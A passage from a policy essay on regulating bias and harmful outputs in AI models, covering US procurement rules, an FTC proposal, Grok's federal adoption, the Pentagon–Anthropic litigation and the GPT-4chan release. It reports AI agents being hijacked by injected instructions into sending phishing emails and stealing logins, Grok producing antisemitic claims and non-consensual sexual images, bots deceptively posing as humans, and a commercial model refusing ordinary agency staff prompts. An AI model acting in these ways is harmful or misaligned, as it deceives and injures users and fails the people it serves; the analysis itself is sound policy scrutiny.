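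The DeepSeek evaluation also tested how the models behave as agents. In simulations, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details. For a company that wants an agent to read its incoming email, this vulnerability is a greater risk than the agent's opinion on Taiwan.

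### Two principles for federal purchases

The main rule on models' views in US federal purchasing is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply it in memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025. CAISI's scores do not determine what the government may buy.

The order contains two principles, which OMB repeats in the memo. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan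 or ideological judgments" in the model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The memo's rule covers only slant that a developer encodes "intentionally". A developer clearly breaks it by writing a hidden instruction to favour one party, but has encoded nothing on purpose if its model leans left because most political documents on the web do. The memo doesn't settle whether a developer breaks the rule if it measures that lean, understands it and releases the model anyway, since it didn't create the slant deliberately but has chosen to keep it.

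A good argument for requiring intent is that no model is fully neutral, so a rule that punished every slanted output would put all vendors in breach. But an agency can't tell from an answer whether its slant was intended. It would need the system prompt, the instructions given to the people who rated answers, or internal messages, and the memo doesn't require agencies to request any of these.

The truth-seeking principle has no such qualification. A false answer to a factual question falls short of it whether or not the developer intended that answer. Every language model makes mistakes, so an agency can't apply the principle literally and still buy a model. It has to decide how many errors to tolerate, and the memo, unlike the Chinese standard, doesn't set a rate.

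OMB relies on documents rather than a test. Agencies must request the four items described earlier, from the acceptable use policy to a way to report bad outputs. They may also request the results of the vendor's bias tests, and the memo gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a suitable method. An agency may also ask whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. A Chinese developer that had trained its model to pass GB/T 45654 would have to say so if an agency asked.

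How much an agency needs to know depends on how it will use the model. OMB suggests that a tool for summarising cybersecurity incidents raises questions of truth more than of neutrality, and that an agency may need more documents for a model that talks to the public. The principles still apply to every language model an agency procures, whatever the use.

The main exemption is for national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are also outside the strict requirements, but the agency should check them before use. The memo also does not govern AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

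Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts at once and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend one. Contracts must make compliance with the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. But under the memo, agencies terminate a contract only if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, so even repeated bad outputs don't end a contract if the vendor agrees to fix the cause. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

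### What the Energy Department added

On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers a letter on how to carry out OMB's memo, with a clause to insert in contracts. The clause defines neutrality differently from the executive order, saying that a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. This definition doesn't mention intent, so a system could violate it through a slant learned unintentionally from web text. The clause keeps the word "intentionally" only in a narrower ban on partisan framing in answers to general questions.

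The contractor must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. It must confirm that the system still complies at least once a year, unless the department sets another schedule. It must also give written notice before making material changes likely to affect the system's accuracy, neutrality or safety. This requirement should reduce the risk that an unannounced edit to the system prompt makes the evidence out of date.

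The clause is less clear about who writes the tests. It describes them as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that the contractor proposes the questions and officials approve them, or that officials decide what to test. The difference matters because a contractor that chooses its own questions can avoid the ones its model answers badly.

If the department finds a material failure, it may send the contractor a written notice and set a deadline for repair. The contractor then has to submit a repair plan and carry it out at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. Officials can therefore respond in proportion to the failure. For example, they could stop a chatbot from answering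 the public while staff continue to use the same model to search documents.

The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, so an office suite with a minor AI feature may not be covered. It excludes national security systems and, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories, so much of the department's scientific work falls outside the clause. The department explained that the policy is hard to apply to basic and applied research and promised further guidance.

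### Criticism of the documents

Six weeks before the Energy Department's letter, Hickok (2026) argued in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB's memo supports unbiased AI in principle but does too little to ensure it. OMB set no minimum level of detail for model cards, so one vendor can describe its training and tests at length while another sends a page of generalities. Vendors also choose and run the tests whose scores they report, and can tune a model to do well on popular tests. The more than 20 public procurement professionals she interviewed all agreed that robust evaluation is needed and thought it should be independent.

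She points out that an earlier OMB memo, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI systems, while M-26-04 doesn't mention it. The omission may matter less than she suggests, because OMB describes the new memo as complementing the earlier one. An agency could reasonably conclude that the older requirement still applies to language models. But a contracting officer who works only from the newer memo won't see that requirement.

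Hickok also objects that complaints about biased outputs go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to create their own process for staff to report violations. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so two agencies could discover the same fault months apart.

Hickok's criticism of how the memo treats existing contracts is harder to answer. Most of the large developers already had federal contracts when OMB issued the memo, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" gives an agency an easy reason to leave those contracts unchanged. A contract with no option to extend may run to its end without the new terms. Hickok would have agencies review all existing contracts immediately and suspend any vendor that can't comply. Suspensions could interrupt services that work well, but an agency could start with a review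 and suspend a vendor only if the results were bad.

The Energy Department's clause meets some of these objections by letting officials approve the tests, require corrections and ask for summaries of user complaints. However, the contractor still runs the tests, and the clause entitles the government to summary results on request rather than every answer. An agency that suspects a problem would benefit from running a few hundred paired prompts itself.

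### Hidden steering as deception

The rules for federal purchases do not protect people who pay for a chatbot at home. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed using its existing powers to protect them. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the FTC (2026) invited comments until July 31.

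A practice is deceptive under the FTC's usual test if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision. The FTC argues that companies have presented AI systems, openly or by implication, as tools that give the best answer they can within technical limits, and that consumers have come to trust them. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC cites a developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept outputs without checking them. A company that secretly trains its model to distort historical facts for ideological reasons therefore misleads its customers about what they are buying.

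Like the executive order, the rule requires intent. A developer might break it by training a model to give a wrong date, but not if the model invents the date because of its technical limits. The developer's reason for doing this doesn't matter, and the FTC's examples include ideological goals, political or public pressure and a wish to avoid liability under state law (Inside Privacy, 2026). Companies may still block content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect and set limits to prevent cyberattacks (Mondaq, *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, 2026).

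A company can avoid the problem by telling users what it has done. The notice has to be clear and prominent enough to change what they expect, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough. A chatbot openly sold as conservative would probably be safe, because people who chose it for that reason couldn't complain of a hidden slant. The proposal allows a company to sell a model with almost any opinions, as long as customers know about them.

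The theory works best for questions of fact. If a developer trains a model to understate the number of deaths in a war, the FTC can compare the answer with the evidence. It can't do that for whether abortion should be legal, because that question has no accurate answer. On such questions, the FTC would have a stronger case against a developer that had promised neutrality than against one that had promised nothing. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) relays an argument that the FTC's legal reach may be narrower than its political language, and gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately steering its chatbot towards liberal views. The FTC could pursue that company over its promise.

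The FTC's proposal singles out one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the FTC says pushes companies to alter outputs that might have a disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one group than on another. If a company steers its model away from accuracy to comply with a state law and doesn't tell users, the FTC may consider that deceptive. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it in this way. Steptoe notes that the courts have not yet ruled on that argument.

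In the earlier example, a model ranks a job applicant lower for having a Nigerian name. A developer that removes this penalty makes the ranking more accurate, so the FTC should have no objection. If the developer instead adjusts the scores until every group has the same share of interviews, whatever the applicants' qualifications, the FTC might call that undisclosed steering, while a state might see it as a way to prevent discrimination. Employers often can't tell which correction a vendor has made, which is a good reason to require disclosure even if the FTC is wrong about state law.

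The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined others in asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". This objection is strong where the FTC relies on an implied promise of accuracy, because the agency has to decide which answers are accurate before it can say that a company distorted them. An administration could use that power to punish answers it dislikes. The objection is weaker when a company has broken an explicit promise and its own instructions to the model prove it.

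The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the statement by early October 2026. DiResta still calls it a proposed statement in the podcast *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. Even a final version would not be a binding regulation, as Mondaq points out. It would explain how the FTC interprets a law that already applies to companies, and a company that disagreed could contest that interpretation in court.

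### Illegal content and prior permission

The European Union does not require models to be politically neutral. Its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, defines illegal content as content that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. A social network may therefore have to remove a chatbot's Holocaust denial in Germany, but an otherwise lawful post supporting a political party is not illegal just because a chatbot wrote it.

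Regulators can also act on systemic risk. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including harm to elections and public debate. The AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A slant that is lawful in each answer could still count as a systemic risk if it reached millions of voters shortly before an election. Regulators would need evidence of the product's reach and its effect on users, as well as a bias score. The European Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal, described earlier, is a last resort and does not ban particular opinions.

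On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process. Developers protested, and within two weeks the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable models. The first version gave officials great discretion, since every language model is somewhat unreliable and it set no threshold for reliability.

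### One fault under several rules

The table shows how each current or proposed rule would probably treat a hypothetical chatbot that, in 3% of its answers to neutral questions about immigrants, says they are less honest than other people. The chatbot picked up this view from its training text, and its developer did not intend it.

| Rule | What officials examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Sampled outputs | The answers count as discrimination, but the model may still pass |
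| M-26-04 | Documents and the developer's intent | No intentional partisan judgment, though the claim may breach truth-seeking |
| Energy Department clause | Default behaviour in the contractor's tests | A demand for correction if officials consider the bias systematic |
| FTC proposal | Undisclosed, deliberate steering | No deception, because the developer didn't steer the model |
| EU rules | Illegal content and systemic risk | Removal where the statement is illegal, and wider action only if the risk is large |

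Suppose that the developer had caused the same answers with a secret instruction. The result of the Chinese test would stay the same, because the test counts risky answers regardless of their cause. In the United States, the developer would have broken the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments, and the FTC would have the kind of case its proposal describes. But officials would need the instruction itself to prove the violation, and the developer could hand over every document that M-26-04 requires without revealing that instruction.

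If the developer then displayed the instruction prominently to every user, that would largely resolve the FTC's objection. It might also end the breach of the neutrality principle, because users could readily see the judgment. The Energy Department could still object to the model's default behaviour, and the chatbot would be just as likely as before to insult an immigrant who asked about her visa.

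## Grok in the United States government

Grok was a practical test of these rules. It posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, the same month that President Trump signed the order on "woke AI" and xAI launched a version of Grok for government customers. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use xAI's models in classified systems, and a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the White House three times to suspend Grok.

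### How Grok entered federal use

In May 2025 Grok produced claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, and within days its outputs expressed "skepticism" about the Holocaust's death toll. Public Citizen (2025), a progressive consumer group, later cited both episodes in a letter to the Office of Management and Budget. At the end of June, the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began a pilot in which staff used Grok to answer general questions, summarise information and create documents, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*.

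The posts praising Hitler followed in early July. xAI blamed outdated instructions, which it removed. FedScoop reported that one had apparently told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims. Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the blame on users. The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to match the tone of a post would make Grok more likely to go along with a hateful one.

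The episode did little to slow xAI's government business. That month the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. xAI was one of the four. GSA also listed "Grok for Government" on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue agencies can buy from.

In August, however, GSA left Grok out of USAi, its new platform for agencies to test AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had deals with GSA that offered their models to agencies for $1, and xAI had none. FedScoop reported no reason for the omission, and GSA said it could still consider Grok for future agreements. The missing deal might explain the omission, as might the Hitler posts. The report described earlier is better evidence of GSA's doubts, because in it GSA found that Grok-4 did not meet its safety expectations for general federal use.

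On September 25, GSA announced an agreement with xAI under OneGov, its programme for government-wide purchasing. Any federal agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, and xAI would send engineers to help. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) notes that this was the longest OneGov deal for AI so far.

In late December the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, for handling sensitive but unclassified information. The Blaze's *Elon Musk's xAI inks new deal with War Department* reports that about three million military and civilian staff could use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he would put leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network". By May 1, 2026, xAI was one of eight companies whose models and services the Pentagon had agreed to use in classified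 systems.

Civilian agencies have shown less interest. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* found more than 400 entries that named a vendor in the government's published list of AI uses. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models. The list has inconsistencies and usually leaves out national security work, so it is weak evidence about the Pentagon's use. The Department of Health and Human Services listed xAI among the vendors it uses for drafting documents and for scheduling and managing social media posts.

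GSA has since written its own contract clause for AI. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). About a month later, GSA issued the clause as a deviation from the usual purchasing regulations (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The next natural deadline for Grok is March 2027, when the OneGov agreement ends. M-26-04 requires GSA to add the truth-seeking and neutrality principles before using an option to extend the agreement.

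### The case for suspension

The first coalition letter, dated August 28, 2025, had more than 30 signatories, who argued that Grok's record was incompatible with the president's order. Besides the episodes from May and July, they listed climate denial and sexual images Grok had made of people without their consent. They also cited M-25-21, an earlier OMB memo, which they read as requiring agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. The government had published no evaluation of Grok, and xAI had released no safety tests.

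The coalition's letter gives the order's number as Executive Order 14099 instead of 14319. The title, date and quoted text are correct, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument, and the later letters use the correct number.

By the time the coalition sent its second letter on October 29, GSA had signed the OneGov agreement, and the coalition could cite testimony from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At a Senate hearing on September 10, Senator Jacky Rosen confronted him with examples of Grok's antisemitism. He replied that her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to prevent. Senator Ed Markey showed him a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be a conservative alternative. Kratsios agreed that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or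 accurate.

Kratsios condemned the outputs Rosen described, but his answer to Markey was conditional, and he didn't say that the product that agencies would buy broke the rules. The coalition therefore overstated his answers when it called them an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violated the order. Grok's description of its own training is also poor evidence of how xAI trained it. Still, after Kratsios's testimony it would be hard for an official to argue that posts like those in July are compatible with the order.

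The third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), shifted the emphasis from Grok's opinions to the images it had made for users. In December 2025 people on X began using Grok to produce sexualised images of women without their consent, and some images involved minors. The deepfake-detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was at one point producing about one non-consensual sexual image a minute. The coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how the government came to deploy it, and publish any safety tests and risk assessments.

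J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy at Public Citizen, makes the legal case at greater length in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, arguing that the failures were foreseeable. Musk had invited users in February 2025 to post their "best unhinged" sexual material from Grok, and the coalition had warned the White House months before the December images. X said it had added safeguards, but independent testers could still get sexualised images, particularly from Grok's own website and app. Branch concludes that if xAI had only partly fixed the problem, its standards were too low for a system used in public administration.

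He presents suspension as ordinary risk management. An agency would pause its use of Grok during a review, without first proving that xAI had done anything wrong, and could resume if the results were good. This argument is persuasive because a pause would cause little disruption or expense. Agencies can get rival models at similar prices, and few civilian offices seem to depend on Grok.

Branch is less convincing when he answers the objection that other models have faults too. He says that risks elsewhere don't excuse Grok's failures, but an agency that suspends Grok will probably use another model instead, so it needs to know whether that model is better. A comparison might well support his argument, since Grok came last of six systems in the Anti-Defamation League's tests.

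### The replies and the case for keeping Grok

OMB and xAI have said little in response. Neither answered Reuters' questions in 2026, and Kratsios's testimony is still the closest to an official reply on Grok's antisemitism. When GSA announced the OneGov agreement, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs its Federal Acquisition Service, said that wide access to advanced AI was essential to efficient and accountable government, according to Observador's *Empresa de inteligência artificial de Musk vai vender serviços ao Governo* (2025). His argument supports buying AI in general but doesn't explain why Grok should be one of the models.

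Musk responded to the accusations about sexual images by saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, that people sometimes get unexpected results by hacking its prompts, and that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. His first statement does not cover images of minors in revealing clothes or of adults who never consented. His point that Grok makes images only on request matters more for a federal office than for X, because few civil servants are likely to ask a work tool for such images.

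A stronger defence of continued use is that xAI removed the instructions it blamed for the July posts, and a federal version of Grok can have different instructions, stricter filters and no image generator. xAI has promised the Pentagon "government-optimized" models. An agency that uses Grok to summarise technical reports can learn little from Grok's old posts on X about what its staff will see.

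Something similar happened in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its staff's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

But the strength of this defence depends on the evidence about the federal version. In February 2026, seven months after the Livermore pilot began, the Energy Department's inventory still listed pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment of Grok as in progress. The Pentagon's plan also gave staff access to "global insights" from X, so its version would not be fully separate from the platform where the July failure occurred. Deleting the July instructions also couldn't have prevented the images in December. After failures in May, July and December, a buyer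 has reason to doubt how thoroughly xAI tests changes to its products, and not only whether it has fixed a particular fault.

An agency could settle much of this in a few days by rerunning the July conversations on the federal version of Grok and testing it on the agency's own tasks. An agency that can't produce these results has a weak reply to Branch's proposal for a pause. The case for a pause is strongest at Health and Human Services, if it still uses xAI for social media, because a bad output there could reach the public under the department's name.

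### Which rule fits which evidence

The coalition's case against Grok combines racist statements, sexual images and missing tests, which raise different legal questions. The letters also say little about M-26-04. OMB issued that memo after the coalition wrote the first two letters, and the third, written seven weeks after the memo, doesn't cite it by number.

Grok's expressed views fall most clearly under M-26-04. Holocaust denial breaches the truth-seeking principle regardless of what xAI intended. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because it requires intent. An instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims is deliberate, but xAI could say it wrote the instruction to make Grok frank.

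Under the memo, the posts give an agency good reason to demand a correction and proof that it worked, but they would support suspending the product only if xAI refused to correct it. The memo also has less force over the OneGov agreement, which predates it, and over the Pentagon's national security systems, which are exempt.

The sexual images are evidence about conduct, because an image of a real woman undressed without her consent injures her even if it expresses no opinion. M-26-04 fits poorly because such an image is neither a wrong answer to a factual question nor a partisan judgment. M-25-21 fits better if the coalition reads it correctly, but an agency would still have to check whether its own version of Grok can make the images. If it can't, the images are mainly evidence that xAI released a dangerous product elsewhere, which is relevant to whether the agency should trust the company.

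Other authorities can act regardless of what the federal version of Grok does. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of sexualised images of minors, Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation, and officials in the European Union, India and Malaysia made inquiries. These authorities act under criminal law, state law and platform rules, and they don't need to decide whether Grok is neutral.

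Missing safety documents are relevant under both sets of rules. xAI can privately give an agency the documents that M-26-04 requires, so the lack of a public safety report doesn't prove that the agency lacks them. The coalition also says that M-25-21 requires GSA to publish its assessment of Grok. The Energy Department itself reported that its testing was unfinished, which is firmer evidence than the coalition's complaint about publication. The unfinished testing supports suspending the department's pilot until the tests are complete, even if Grok never says anything offensive there.

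### Why the Pentagon excluded Claude

The Pentagon was removing Claude while it was bringing Grok in. The court record shows that the dispute with Anthropic began as an argument over what the Pentagon could use Claude for, although President Trump made it sound like an objection to Claude's opinions when he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce these limits technically. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions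 but kept these two.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and didn't call it unsafe. He told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both complained about Anthropic's terms of service and its attempt to "strong-arm" the military, but neither mentioned anything Claude had written.

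In later documents, officials objected to the model itself, mostly by predicting problems with it. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him complaining on television of a "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". In court, the government said Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

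The dispute began with a demand about contractual limits on Claude's use. Officials also came to object to values they thought Anthropic might build into the model, but Michael's memo gave no example of a biased answer. The government later pointed to CDC prompts that Claude had refused, but the Pentagon wasn't using that version of Claude.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The law at issue in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't meet this definition.

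The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the usage limits had been in force for two years, during which officials had praised Claude and given Anthropic a high security clearance. On March 4, after the designation, Michael had also written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic across the whole government for its public statements.

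Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects that the ruling gives too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to end its own contract, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes army uniforms should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

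The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case on September 25. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The two judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

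Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Lin had given both incidents much less weight. The refusals came from the commercial model, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to the use of Claude in the operation officials cited. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, a standard much easier for the government to meet.

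The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

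The appeals court came closer than Lin to treating a model's built-in values as grounds for exclusion, but it was concerned with what Claude might refuse to do, not with offensive opinions. Its reading of the law could arguably apply to Grok too, because a developer that edits a system prompt also changes how a product operates. If such an edit made intelligence summaries unreliable, the Pentagon might be able to exclude the product without proving that the developer meant harm.

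## Restricted release, correction and withdrawal

An agency with doubts about Grok or Claude has options between using the model everywhere and excluding it. It can limit who uses the model, label it, filter its outputs, change its system prompt or ask the developer to retrain it. It can also keep using the model and set conditions in advance for withdrawing it. These measures fix different faults, and several of them stop working once other people have copies of the weights.

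### What each measure can fix

Limiting a model's users or purposes changes who reads its answers without changing the answers themselves. This suits a model that is useful to a few people and harmful to others, such as one that writes realistic hate speech for researchers who build hate-speech detectors. The developer needs a way to enforce the limit. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Researchers sent inputs to a copy that OpenAI kept, and companies needed OpenAI's approval before building the model into their products.

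A label shows readers what kind of model they are using, and under the FTC's proposal a prominent label could prevent a charge of deception. It does little for someone insulted by the model's output. It also may not stop a slanted model from persuading people, since Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising a model's bias protected their participants.

An output filter blocks answers that it classifies as objectionable. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is abusive, and a filter blocks 95% of the abusive answers but also 1% of the acceptable ones. Out of a million answers, it blocks 950 abusive answers and lets 50 through. It also blocks 9,990 acceptable answers, more than ten for every abusive answer it blocks. A filter that reads one answer at a time also can't detect unequal treatment, because a low score for a job applicant looks harmless until someone compares it with the score for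 another applicant with an identical CV.

A developer can quickly change a system prompt and easily reverse the change, but a new prompt can only suppress a fault in the weights, not remove it. The fault may return when another company uses the same model with a different prompt.

Retraining can remove a view from the weights, but it can also introduce new faults, so the developer has to repeat the tests the model passed as well as the one it failed.

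Monitoring catches faults that testing missed, but it helps only if somebody acts on the results. A preset trigger makes action more likely, because staff choose the threshold before they have a popular product to defend. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and its owner accepts one abusive answer per 100,000 conversations, or ten a day on average. If the owner promises to withdraw the chatbot whenever there are 20 or more in a day, chance alone will set off the trigger less than twice a year on average. If the true rate doubles, the trigger has about a 53% chance of going off on the first day, and if the rate quadruples, it almost certainly will. People have to confirm the answers that an automatic labeller flags, because a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day.

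Withdrawing a hosted product stops it from doing further harm, but can't undo the effects of what users have already read. Withdrawal is much easier when there is an earlier version or process to return to. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in 2025, and a housing association can go back to sorting repair requests by hand if it still has staff who know how.

### GPT-4chan and copies of the weights

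Withdrawal works much less well after a developer has published the weights. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, built "GPT-4chan" to imitate /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. He fine-tuned an existing open model, GPT-J, on posts from 2016 to 2019 (The Gradient, 2022). *Automated Trolling* reports that the dataset contained more than 134 million posts.

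Kilcher then used the model to run bots on /pol/, where they posed as people to unsuspecting users and wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. On June 3 he published a video about the experiment. After running the bots, he also put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its model card warned of hate speech and strongly recommended against real-world deployment unless the deployer understood the model's behaviour well and set strict limits on its use.

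In *Decision to Post*, on Hugging Face's message board, the user KCramer accepted the reasons for training the model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate". Hugging Face had still decided to keep the model available, provided that the model card and video carried warnings and visitors couldn't try it on the page. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study places like 4chan, whose text sometimes ends up in the training data of ordinary models.

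He also mentioned that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This was a poor reason to keep the model. The Gradient points out that on the multiple-choice version all the models did worse than random guessing, because they had learned the misconceptions. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of posts probably made GPT-4chan forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would raise its score without making it more truthful.

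In the same thread, the doctor and safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner proposed the system medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their research, sign an agreement, and may have to pass a course in research ethics. Hugging Face hurriedly released a "gating" feature that limited access to the model, then disabled access altogether. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

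In his defence, Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that people could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-J or a list of swear words. It was a fair question, because the harm a release does depends on what people could already do without it. But anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot could now skip the work of collecting data and fine-tuning a model. A lack of documented harm after a few days also proves little when nobody can see what people do with their copies. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that developers who keep weights closed often cite this inability to monitor use, along with the difficulty of revoking access.

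By the earlier comparison of harm and benefit, a developer can accept a much higher risk of harm if it can withdraw the model quickly. Suppose that withholding a harmless model loses 100 units of benefit, and that a harmful model does one unit of harm a day. If the developer can detect the fault and withdraw a hosted model within five days, the harm is 5 units, and release is worthwhile as long as the probability that the model is harmful is below 100/105, or about 95%. If the developer publishes the weights and copies stay in use for 1,000 days, the limit falls to 100/1,100, or about 9%. A developer can start with a hosted version and publish the weights later, but it can't recall the copies once the weights are published.

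On June 21, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed. The signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They objected to Kilcher's use of the model to post hateful comments without saying that a bot had written them.

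### Models trained on old texts

Historians have a different reason to want a model with objectionable views. A modern model playing a newspaper reader of 1913 has already learned about the First World War, and no prompt can fully remove that knowledge. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe how they and colleagues at the University of Zurich have tried to avoid this problem by training their Ranke-4B models only on texts published before a fixed date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that the cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946 and that each model has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

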